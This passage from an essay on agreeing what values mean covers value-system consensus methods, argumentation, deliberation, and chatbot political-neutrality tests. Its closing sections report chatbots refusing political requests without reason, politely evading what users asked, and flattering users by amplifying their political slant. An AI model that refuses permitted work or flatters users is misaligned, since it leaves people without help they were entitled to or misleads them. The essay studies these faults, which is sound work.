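The labels on the two agreements are the wrong way round. The one labelled permissive clearly belongs to the more religious countries, and the other to the less religious countries. The paper's other observation, that both groups judge divorce more favourably than adoption, still holds when the labels are swapped.

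The table also shows the effect of lopsided weights. Under religiosity, the first agreement is harsher than the average of the more religious countries, especially on divorce, because Georgia's weight of 0.94 for religiosity gives it an influence of 1/0.06², or about 278. The next highest is Montenegro's, at 59. Applying the formula to the 17 more religious countries gives −0.61 for adoption and −0.36 for divorce, very close to the published figures. Georgia has about as much influence on these results as the other 16 countries combined. The method was meant to avoid giving people a consensus that represents somebody else, but the agreement for this group largely reflects Georgia's grounding.

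### Does a better fit mean a better agreement?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially higher individual utilities than with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. The new method maximises this utility, which is the negative of the cost in the formula above. The older method minimises a different distance, so it would probably have produced lower utilities even if both methods had formed a single agreement.

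Adding groups also raises the best possible total utility almost automatically. When a group splits in two, each half can keep the old agreement and be no worse off, and can usually find one that suits it better. If all 876 residents were in groups of one, everyone would have the maximum utility of zero, but there would be no agreement. The researchers recognise this trade-off. They chose eight groups because the utilities covered nearly the same range as with 45, but their results cannot show whether eight is better than three for any practical purpose.

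Researchers could learn more by comparing the method with ordinary clustering that uses the same number of groups, asking residents whether they accept their group's agreement, or testing whether the agreement predicts their views on a policy the method had not used. The claimed advantages of decentralisation are also untested. In principle, people's programs could protect privacy by sharing data only with their neighbours, but in both studies every participant could find every other participant at every step.

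### One grounding, several sets of weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also divide a society into groups, but only by the weights people give to values, because they assume a shared grounding. In their 2025 paper they defend this assumption by appealing to socialisation, the process by which people who grow up in the same society absorb its values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives medicine as an example of a field with near-consensus on what its values mean.

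Among the 388 Swiss rail travellers, the 2025 method found about 262 people who cared mostly about comfort, 88 who gave travel time a weight of 0.70, and 38 who gave cost a weight of 0.89. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the second group as in the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the third. Using three sets of weights instead of one raised the share of choices that the model reproduced from 81 to 85 per cent. The groups are easy to interpret because the method assumes that "comfort" has the same definition for everybody, so we can say that the first group cares more about it than the third.

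Such comparisons are not possible with the groups formed by Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues. Their method links two people only if both their ratings and their weights are similar, so people with identical groundings can end up in different groups because they care about different values. The number of groups is therefore a poor guide to how many meanings a value has in a population. A designer could find that out by running the method on the ratings alone.

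Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well the shared grounding fits, which they call *coherence*. Each person answers questions about which of two options is better aligned with a given value. The coherence for that value is the share of a person's answers that the shared grounding reproduces, averaged over everyone. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over all values. If the only question is whether a handgun ban improves security, and a city splits evenly on it, no shared grounding can score above 0.5.

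On the Swiss data, coherence was 1.000 for all three values. This score does not show whether the travellers agreed, because they never answered questions about the values. The researchers generated the answers from the features of the routes, using the same rule for every traveller. For instance, a faster route always counted as more time-efficient.

The 2026 paper tested a later version of the method on simulated agents. In a firefighting task, coherence was 0.97 for professionalism and 0.95 for proximity, which here means trying to save lives whatever the consequences. In a driving task, it was 0.89 for achievement, 0.88 for safety and 0.75 for comfort. The researchers built all the agents in each task from a single true grounding, so coherence was imperfect because the model had not learned that grounding exactly, not because the agents disagreed.

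### What a low coherence score should trigger

A score of 0.75 can occur even among agents who agree completely, so the first response to a low score should be to check for learning errors. One check is to train separate models on the answers of different people or groups, then test them on answers held back from training. If the separate models do no better than the shared one, the low score probably comes from learning errors or inconsistent answers. If they do much better, the people probably ground the value differently.

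The next step is to check where the errors fall. A coherence of 0.9 could mean that one person in ten disagrees with the shared grounding on every question, or that the population splits evenly on a fifth of the questions and agrees on the rest. In the first case, the minority may need its own agreement. In the second, the disputed questions may have something in common, such as a context that needs a separate grounding. A high average is also of little use if the few disputed questions include the one the city has to decide.

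Neither paper proposes a score below which designers should give up the assumption of a shared grounding. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and suggests that future work learn a separate grounding for each agent. Currently, the method produces a single best grounding even for a society that doesn't share one, so differences in what agents mean by a value may show up as differences in how much weight they seem to give it.

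### Leaving out a disputed value

Abia and colleagues propose leaving out any value on which people's judgements vary too widely. This is a compromise between forcing a single grounding and forming several. A program could, for instance, compare the variance of the judgements with a threshold.

For the four friends, the variance averaged over the two ways to travel is 6.5 for power, 6.0 for tradition and 4.9 for safety. A threshold of 7 keeps all three values and a threshold of 4 removes them all. A threshold of 5 leaves only safety, and on average the friends rate car sharing slightly safer than the private car, 4.0 to 3.5. But the first friend gave safety a weight of 0.2, so the consensus leaves out four fifths of what matters to him. Only the second friend gave safety more than half of his weight.

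Variance also detects small minorities poorly. If a city splits evenly between judgements of 0.8 and −0.8 on whether a handgun ban promotes security, the variance is 0.64. If only 5 per cent of residents judge it at −0.8 and the rest at 0.8, the variance is 0.12, though the two groups disagree just as strongly. A threshold between these figures would drop security in the first case and keep the majority's version of it in the second. People who want a value excluded could also give extreme answers to push its variance over the threshold.

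Omitting a value is probably most defensible when the remaining values are enough to decide the question. If every friend preferred car sharing for safety reasons, and the disputed values were unlikely to change anyone's mind, the group would not need to agree on what power or tradition means. In other cases, the program should at least tell people which values it has left out and how much weight people gave those values.

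### When several groups share one decision

The friends are planning a trip together. With a limit of 7, the last three form a group, and each of them prefers car sharing by their own ratings and weights. The first friend prefers the private car. If he is willing to drive alone, two agreements are enough. If the friends want to travel in the same vehicle, they still have to choose between car sharing and the private car, although they now know more precisely how they disagree.

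Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the Dutch municipality could propose different policies for different areas where one group has a large majority. Each group's agreement then becomes a context-indexed grounding. This approach works for policies that an area can carry out alone, such as letting residents generate their own energy, but not for a plan to make the whole municipality a national energy supplier. The eight groups may also be scattered across every village, because the method doesn't use data on where people live.

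If the municipality must choose one policy, it needs a way to combine the groups' rankings. It cannot choose a policy that no group ranks last, because each of the six comes last or joint last in at least one group. Each also comes first or joint first in at least two. The municipality could calculate each policy's average rank, counting every group equally. The plan to supply energy to the rest of the country would then win, with an average rank of 2.9. Yet Lera-Leri and colleagues report that participants gave this plan an average of only 4.7 of their 100 points, the fewest of all six. The policy under which the municipality takes the lead received 29.

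Part of this discrepancy may come from treating relevance as merit, but group size probably matters too. The researchers give no sizes for the eight groups, and a group of five people should not count as much as one of five hundred. Weighting the groups by size would correct that, but it would also bring back the problems of a single consensus, because a group with more than half the residents could outvote the other seven on everything.

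The groups may still make the remaining disagreement easier to handle because, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues point out, negotiation scales poorly to large populations. A meeting of 876 residents could hardly go through everyone's understanding of leadership or self-determination, but eight delegates could, if the residents recognise the agreements as their own.

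## Arguing and negotiating over what a value means

If delegates from the two camps in the gun debate met, one would probably say that a handgun ban makes the city more secure, and the other would deny it. This seemingly factual disagreement could persist even if both accepted the same forecasts of shootings and burglaries, because they differ over what counts as security. Philosophers of language and computer scientists have both studied what people are doing when they disagree in this way, and whether it can help them make progress.

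### Disputes over how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of exchange a *metalinguistic negotiation*. The speakers use the same word in competing ways, and each recommends their own use by speaking that way. In one example, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree on how it tastes, and no settled standard determines how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. Oscar's threshold is lower than Callie's, so both of them say something true.

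Plunkett and Sundell argue that Oscar and Callie still disagree. On their view, people disagree when they accept things that make rationally incompatible demands on them. Oscar accepts that the cooks should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie accepts that they should not. They would clearly disagree if they stated these views outright, and the views are just as incompatible when they are only implied. The dispute is also worth having, because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy.

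The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Two officials using these different definitions could agree on everything that happens during waterboarding, yet one could truthfully call it torture and the other truthfully deny it. They would still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

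Chalmers's procedure set aside any remaining disagreement about how people ought to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell count it as a real disagreement, whose importance depends on what people do with the word. In a computer system, it is easy to find out what the word is used for. If uHelp blocked requests that scored as unfair, for example, members arguing about what "fair" means would be arguing about who gets help.

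Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, distinguish kinds of dispute about a word in ways that are useful to a designer. Some disputes are descriptive, such as whether people around here would call a man of a certain height tall. A survey can settle those, but not how people should use the word. Speakers may also agree on a word's general meaning and dispute only a threshold. Two single parents might both base fairness on balanced give and take, but disagree about whether a member may request up to 125 or 150 per cent of the help she has given. If one of them instead based fairness on an even split of the work, the dispute would be deeper, because they would disagree about what the threshold should apply to.

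Some philosophers think this account undermines itself. Plunkett and Sundell treat differences in how speakers apply "torture" as evidence that they mean different things by it. But the speakers probably also differ about what the word is for, such as whether collective security affects what counts as torture. By the same reasoning, they would have different roles for the word in mind, so they would not be disagreeing about which definition best fills a single role. These critics prefer the traditional view that both speakers share one meaning and at least one of them is mistaken about what it covers. The objection has less force for a program, because the code fixes the role of "unfair" and everyone can see what happens to a request that scores as unfair.

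Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are metalinguistic, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards. They have speakers choose the best use of a word by its existing social role. But if waterboarding is wrong, for example, it is not because the word "torture" carries legal penalties. Rast proposes that speakers share a core meaning, a lowest common denominator that rests mainly on their need to coordinate. Brun similarly suggests that agreement on some clear instances may be enough to keep people talking about the same subject.

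*What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (Marques, 2017) raises the objection that matters most in practice. It argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a dispute about values. Marques gives the example of a sexist and ignorant art critic who refuses to praise an excellent painter until he becomes infatuated with her, and then calls her painting beautiful. His reason for using the word serves his interests in the conversation but has nothing to do with the painting. Similarly, a uHelp member who constantly asks for help might press for a definition of fairness that ignores requests, simply because it suits him. A designer who records only which definition people supported would count this member's support the same as anyone else's, which is a reason to ask for people's arguments as well.

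### What value-based argumentation can settle

Computer scientists represent a debate as a graph in which arrows show which arguments attack which others. In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon added values to these graphs. In his *value-based argumentation*, each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack succeeds, and so defeats its target, unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. The audience can accept a set of arguments if none of them defeats another and together they defeat every argument that defeats one of them.

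Take three arguments about the handgun ban:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Pass the ban, because fewer people will be shot | Security | B and C |
| B: Reject it, because adults should decide what they own | Freedom | A |
| C: Reject it, because residents need guns to stop intruders | Security | A |

Suppose first that nobody has thought of C. For an audience that ranks security first, A defeats B and B's attack on A fails, so the city should pass the ban. An audience that ranks freedom first gets the opposite result. Each audience has a definite answer and can see why the other audience's answer is different.

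With C in the graph, the audience that puts freedom first still rejects the ban, because B defeats A. It accepts B and C. But for the audience that puts security first, A and C now defeat each other, because they promote the same value. This audience can accept A alone, or it can accept B and C together, since C defeats A, which would otherwise defeat B. It can't use its ranking of values to choose between these two options.

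Bench-Capon showed that each audience gets a single answer as long as the graph has no loop of attacks among arguments that all promote the same value. A grounding conflict can create such a loop. The method therefore handles disagreements about weights well but leaves the meaning of each value unchanged. Osman and d'Inverno describe existing work in this tradition as persuading people how to act, and propose extending it to arguments about the value system itself. Someone who changes their taxonomy of values may then act differently.

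### Arguments that attack a grounding

To argue about what a value means, we have to state a premise that the labels hide. Argument A combines the forecast that the ban will reduce the number of people shot with the grounding that fewer people shot means more security. Argument C combines the forecast that residents will be less able to stop intruders with the grounding that being able to stop them is part of security. Once these premises are stated, an opponent can attack either the forecast or the grounding. Doing so may also show that the two groundings are compatible. If both camps accept that security includes both having fewer people shot and being able to stop intruders, they disagree only about how important each is.

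Research on mismatched ontologies offers a model for arguing over what a value means. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines a program's terms and how they relate. Two programs with different ontologies have to work out which of their terms correspond. In *Argumentation over Ontology Correspondences in MAS* (2007), Laera, Blacoe and colleagues have the programs argue about each proposed match, using different kinds of evidence, such as similar names or similar positions in the two hierarchies. Each program ranks the kinds of evidence, much as Bench-Capon's audiences rank values, and the programs look for matches that both can accept.

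For groundings, the disputed claims would be that a certain property counts towards a certain value in a certain context. The kinds of evidence would become kinds of reasons, such as whether a rule fits clear cases, serves its purpose or is easy to check. The 63-year-old with bad hips, for example, objects to a rule that lets only people over 65 ask for help without giving any. She can cite her own case as one the rule gets wrong. A defender could reply that the app can check someone's date of birth but not the condition of their hips. Members who care most about clear cases will side with her, and those who care most about easy checking will keep the age limit. Once they see why they disagree, somebody may suggest also exempting anyone with a doctor's note. A formula that combined the original proposals would not have produced that rule unless somebody had already proposed it.

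The analogy has limits. Programs that match vocabularies only need to interpret each other's terms, and each can keep its own. They can also drop a disputed match, whereas a council has to vote on the ban. People who are tied over the grounding may also end up tied over which kinds of reasons matter most.

Osman and d'Inverno doubt that ordinary users can be expected to work through the exact importances and links in a taxonomy, but they think people can approve or reject parts of what a program has learned about their values. Most people also seem able to argue about a case, like the one about the bad hips.

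### Judging a rule through someone else's values

Before arguing or negotiating, it helps to know how a proposal looks to the other side. Montes and colleagues provide a formula for this, *perspective-dependent alignment*:

alignment = Σ p(z) × f(z).

The sum is over the possible outcomes z of a rule. Here p(z) is the probability of z, and f(z) is how well z satisfies a value as a given person understands it, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent can use its own f or its estimate of someone else's. It can also estimate what the other person thinks the agent's f is.

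In their example, Alice and Bob compete for fishing spots. The default rule allows them to fight. The second rule lets whoever wins a race to a spot fish there. The third has Alice announce a spot in advance and gives her the right to it if she goes there. Alice grounds achievement in her income as a share of the most she could earn, but believes that Bob grounds it in how much more he earns than she does. She grounds equality in a low Gini index, and believes that he grounds it in the ratio of the lower income to the higher. For both, power means winning fights and races, benevolence means having no fights or races, and conformity means keeping to one's announcement. The table gives Alice's score first, then her estimate of Bob's.

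| Value | Default | Race | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Total | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

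The two groundings of equality look different but do not really conflict here. With only two positive incomes, the Gini index always falls when the ratio of the lower to the higher rises, so Alice and Bob would rank any two outcomes the same way. They differ only in scale. Achievement is another matter. The scores for the announcement rule fit incomes of about 10 for Alice and 5 for Bob. She has earned as much as possible, while he sees himself as far behind. (With these incomes, Alice's equality score should be 0.67. The published 0.84 appears to come from halving the Gini index, but correcting it would not change which rule she prefers.)

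If Alice had assumed that Bob shared her groundings, she would have put his total for the announcement rule at about 2.2 instead of 0.13. Even 0.13 is his highest total for any rule, so she expects him to accept it. But the totals give every value the same weight. If achievement matters to Bob more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the other values, he prefers the default rule, even though fights occur under it. Montes and colleagues treat the default as what happens when talks fail, so he would have no reason to agree to the announcement rule.

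Alice also estimates what Bob knows. She believes that he overlooks her travel costs and so may overestimate her income. The method's weak point is that somebody has to write down Alice's beliefs about Bob, and the example, which has no human participants, doesn't show how accurate such beliefs tend to be. The method also assumes that Bob predicts people's behaviour the same way Alice does.

### Persuasion and bargaining

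One way Alice could try to win Bob over is by persuading him that achievement means doing well by one's own standard, however much other people catch. If he came to ground achievement as she does, his score for it under the announcement rule would rise from −0.87 to 0.5, and his total from 0.13 to 1.5.

Alice could also offer to draw lots for who announces. If the two are otherwise alike, Bob would then come out ahead as often as behind, so his achievement score would average 0 by his own grounding. He would also score 0.5 for conformity, because he would keep to an announcement half the time. His total would again be 1.5, but this time Alice's would fall by 0.75.

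A program given only the totals could not tell whether Bob had changed his mind or accepted a better deal, but the difference matters when a new question comes up. Bob will judge the next rule by his own catch if he has changed his mind, but will keep comparing himself with Alice if he has only struck a bargain. A system should therefore store what people agreed to separately from what they think a value means. Otherwise it may treat a concession as evidence of what someone believes.

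Persuasion and bargaining also go wrong in different ways. Alice's strength or wealth has no bearing on whether her argument about achievement is any good, but it matters a great deal when she bargains with Bob. If she had a bigger boat and won most of the fights, she would have less to lose from a failed negotiation and could refuse to draw lots. Montes and colleagues acknowledge that the agreed rules may favour some agents over others, depending on how the negotiation works and how much power each agent has. Their example fixes the announcer in advance, which gives Alice an advantage before anyone speaks.

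Bargaining is often the better choice when people need to settle only one decision. Ana and Ben each support a basic income for reasons the other rejects, so they can vote for it without bargaining or agreeing on what fairness means. Persuasion becomes more important when a program will apply an interpretation of the value to many future cases that nobody has negotiated.

### Experiments with reasons and cases

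With funding from OpenAI, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested a method for comparing the values of large numbers of people in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a situation and turned their answers into short descriptions of values. Participants then judged, for pairs of these values, whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. Each such judgement adds an arrow to a *moral graph*, which shows the values participants considered wiser in each situation.

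About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, though nobody had designated these people as experts.

The descriptions are more specific than labels like "compassion", but most would need further work before a program could use them to score an answer. The approval figures are impressive for such divisive topics, but they measure satisfaction with the process. They don't show whether participants changed their own understanding of a value, because the judgements about wisdom concerned someone else's change of mind.

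The three researchers later defended the general approach with a larger group in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that a model of preferences can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not why. The first group may care about finding the truth, and the second about dignity and safety. People can debate and refine these reasons, whereas a difference in rankings alone looks like a difference in taste. The paper describes a hypothetical assistant that asks what a user means by health and learns that she wants vitality and joy more than a long life. It concedes that work on such structured models of value is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

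Discussing concrete cases is a more direct way to work on a grounding. Two students may both support a ban on "unfair help" and find they disagree only when somebody asks whether it covers a friend correcting a classmate's grammar. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people propose, criticise and revise policies by discussing and voting on such cases. In a field study in two university courses, students who used it reached more consensus and wrote better-supported course policies than students whose system did not guide them to use cases. This is good evidence that cases help groups write rules together. But classmates already have a lot in common, and a course policy matters less to them than a gun law does to a city's residents.

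Much larger experiments have used AI as a mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model draft a group statement from people's written opinions and revise it in response to their criticisms. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, people can share an opinion of a statement without agreeing on what its words mean. Both camps in the gun debate could endorse "the city should take reasonable steps to keep residents secure" without coming any closer to agreeing on what security is.

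Researchers could measure a change in meaning by asking each person, before and after the discussion, how well each of several fully described outcomes satisfies one named value. The outcomes should include some the group never discussed. If people's judgements converge on those too, they have probably come to share a rule. If their judgements converge only on the outcomes they discussed, they may have compromised on a few cases or remembered what the group decided.

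Discussion can be useful even when people don't end up agreeing. Abia and colleagues cite evidence that it can produce a *meta-agreement*, a shared view of what the disagreement is about. Suppose three council members rank a handgun ban, a licensing scheme and no restrictions:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ban | Licensing | No restrictions |
| Y | Licensing | No restrictions | Ban |
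| Z | No restrictions | Ban | Licensing |

Different majorities prefer the ban to licensing, licensing to no restrictions, and no restrictions to the ban, so each option loses to another. Z puts licensing last because he thinks half-measures cost money and protect nobody. If discussion leads him to see the options as stricter and looser versions of the same policy, he may move licensing to second place. Licensing then beats both alternatives, though all three members still have different favourites.

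List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens receives information and discusses an issue. After deliberation, participants' rankings fitted a single scale more closely, especially on issues that had received less public attention. This is more encouraging for obscure policy questions than for guns, where most people have heard the arguments many times.

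### Groupthink, polarization and cost

Meetings can also make people's judgements worse. Abia and colleagues warn of groupthink, in which pressure for unanimity silences dissent, and of polarization, in which discussion drives members towards more extreme positions. They also mention dominant voices. All three can produce an agreement that looks like success. If the single parents on uHelp met and quickly agreed that fairness means balanced give and take, good arguments could have persuaded them, or a parent who disagreed may have kept quiet to avoid seeming greedy.

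Unlike a formula, a discussion can also produce different results when the same people repeat it, because the outcome depends on who attends, who speaks first and which cases come up. A city could run several groups separately and compare their groundings. If the groundings differ widely, the city should be wary of adopting any one of them as the view of its residents.

The most obvious drawback is time. If all 876 participants from the Dutch energy consultation spoke for five minutes each, the meeting would last 73 hours. It is also hard to get people to come. Abia and colleagues report that the participatory budget in Paris, considered one of the most successful, attracted about 6.5 per cent of the population in 2023, and that participants in such schemes were wealthier than average in some studies. Small meetings take less time, but the people who can spare an evening may differ from those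 who can't in what they think fairness means in practice.

A formula is not always cheaper than discussion, though. Current methods for estimating value systems need people's written reasons for their choices, and a small town may not be able to afford the surveys to collect them. Abia and colleagues suggest that discussion could be cheaper there, but that the participants may be unrepresentative.

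The Delphi method combines the two. Experts answer a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a confident speaker to dominate and easier for others to change their minds. For a grounding, the questionnaire could consist of cases, and the summary could include people's reasons. If the remaining differences are small, the organisers can take the median of the final answers. If two camps remain, as they probably would on guns, the organisers can at least report which cases divide them and why.

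## Letting the designer decide

Some groups will still be split after several rounds of questionnaires, and many projects never hold a round because they have a launch date to meet. The people who build or own the system can then choose the grounding without anyone else's consent, which is called *designer fiat*. They can still ask for advice. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decides whether to act on the feedback.

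Osman and d'Inverno mention several ways to settle a group's values, including imposing them. A company might define an assistive robot's values in advance, a hospital might convene an elected board, or an app's users might vote. But Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree only on the abstract concepts, and engineers to define the properties that a computer checks. Users who vote for "fairness" would still depend on an engineer's idea of how to measure it.

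### Open and hidden fiat

Designers use fiat openly when they publish their grounding and present it as a decision about values. The fiat is hidden when they make that decision through a technical choice and nobody presents it as one about values, as when the designer of a risk score gets calibration by default.

The fairness taxonomy for uHelp leaves room for a smaller example. Its *even split* property requires the difference between the actual division of tasks and a perfectly even one to stay below a set tolerance. Osman and d'Inverno suggest two standard formulas for the difference and leave the choice to whoever writes the program. One is the earth mover's distance. If moving a task between any two volunteers costs the same, this is the share of tasks that would have to change hands to make the split even. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for four volunteers is the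 sum of p × ln(4p), where p is each volunteer's share of the tasks. Suppose four volunteers do twelve tasks a month:

| Tasks per volunteer | Earth mover's distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With a tolerance of 0.28, the earth mover's distance passes only the month in which one volunteer did nothing, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence passes only the month in which one volunteer did more than half the work. So the programmer who picks the formula decides which month is worse. The volunteers may have strong views about that, but nobody is likely to ask them, because the question looks statistical.

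### When a grounding misses what people agreed

Designers can also get a grounding wrong by accident, as Osman and d'Inverno did when they reversed uHelp's limit on the ratio of requests to offers. Elsewhere in the same paper, they state the single parents' idea correctly, but in versions that differ slightly. In one, a member must not ask for more help than she volunteers. In a second, her offers must outnumber her requests, and in a third, she asks for exactly as much as she has volunteered. A member with three requests and three offers breaks only the second rule, while one with two requests and ten offers breaks only the third.

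Reversing the inequality would not cover everyone either. The parents were worried about members who keep asking and never offer, but the program can't calculate a ratio for them because it would have to divide by zero.

In their 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach take a method for catching such errors from the social sciences. They treat fairness as a *construct*, something nobody can observe directly and that designers have to infer from things they can observe. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when somebody repeats it. It has *construct validity* if it captures the construct it is supposed to capture. To find out, designers can ask several questions:

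- Does the measure look plausible on its face?
- Does it cover the whole construct, and is there an agreed understanding of what the construct is?
- Does it agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity)?
- Does it also pick up something different (discriminant validity)?
- Does it relate to other facts in the way one would expect?
- What happens to people when an institution uses it?

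The reversed ratio is reliable, since it gives the same wrong answer every time, but it fails the question about plausibility. A designer could have found this out in ten minutes by describing three invented members to the parents and asking who was behaving fairly.

However, validity checks can only test a measure against a given meaning of fairness. They can show that the ratio misses what the single parents meant by fairness, but not that the parents should have meant it. Jacobs and Wallach recognise that fairness is an essentially contested construct and want designers to state which understanding of it they are trying to measure.

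### Three definitions of political neutrality

Chatbots are a good test of open fiat, because two leading companies and the US government each published a definition of political neutrality in the second half of 2025.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order separately requires truthful answers to factual questions. It contains no test for whether a model meets these requirements, but it lets vendors satisfy its transparency rule by disclosing documents such as the model's standing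 instructions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each with five questions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
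- covering one side of an issue when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

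*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares models' answers to pairs of prompts that approach an issue from opposite sides, such as requests for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Its main score, even-handedness, measures whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. It also reports how often models refuse and how often they acknowledge opposing views within an answer.

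These measures rank models differently even within Anthropic's own test. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31 per cent of its answers, more often than Gemini, yet Gemini scored highest for even-handedness and Llama 4 by far the lowest. A model can write equally good essays for two sides without mentioning opposing views in either, or it can mention them in every essay and still put more effort into one side.

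Between the three definitions there is more room for conflict. The table applies each of them, as written, to four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's even-handedness score | The executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies the user's slant, equally for left and right | Fails | Passes | Probably passes, because the user prompted it |
| Refuses every political request | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |
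| Volunteers left-leaning opinions that the developer never intended | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear, because the rule for developers covers only intentional encoding |
| Lists systemic racism among several explanations of a pay gap | Passes | Passes | Fails on a strict reading |

The last row depends on the order's own account of DEI, which includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. On a strict reading, this creates a grounding conflict that no model can avoid by wording its answer more carefully. On a milder reading, mentioning a view is different from manipulating an answer in its favour. But a cautious vendor might still train its model to leave the explanation out, and OpenAI's test could then penalise the answer for one-sided coverage.

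### What the scores measure

Both companies use language models as graders, so what the value means in practice depends partly on how the grader model applies its instructions. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading and agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of the pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85 per cent. This is good evidence that the grading is reliable but weaker evidence that it is valid, since two graders with the same instructions can make the same mistakes.

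The remaining 8 per cent includes a real difference of interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4. The choice of grader partly decides whether polite evasion counts as even-handed, which is a question about what the value means.

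OpenAI's score may lack discriminant validity. A model could dismiss users and amplify their slant without favouring either party, because these are faults in how it treats the person it is talking to. If the model became less effusive, its bias score would fall even if its politics stayed the same. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, similarly finds that the test measures something different from what OpenAI's talk of objectivity suggests.

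OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It acknowledges that the figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

People outside the companies have used other measures. Schaul (2026), in the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to several models and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, the most of any model, while Gemini gave both sides in over 90 per cent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57 per cent and only left-leaning arguments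 in the rest. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude. The word limit probably matters, because a model that would normally describe both sides in three paragraphs has to leave something out.

A Swedish study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on just over 148,000 texts about 107 Swedish issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parliamentary parties' positions. GPT stood out because its texts were mostly neutral. Only Grok deviated significantly, on migration, crime and gender.

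The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in country, tasks and possibly model versions, and they measure different things. A model that took the left's side on half the issues and the right's side on the other half could end up in the middle of Swedish politics, while the Post would count every answer as one-sided. "Political bias" therefore has poor convergent validity as a single quantity, and anyone who cites a score should say which construct it measures.

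The Post's measure also has trouble with plausibility. Gemini offered both sides even on whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. If neutrality means presenting two sides of every question, Gemini gave the best answer, but many people would consider it a defect.

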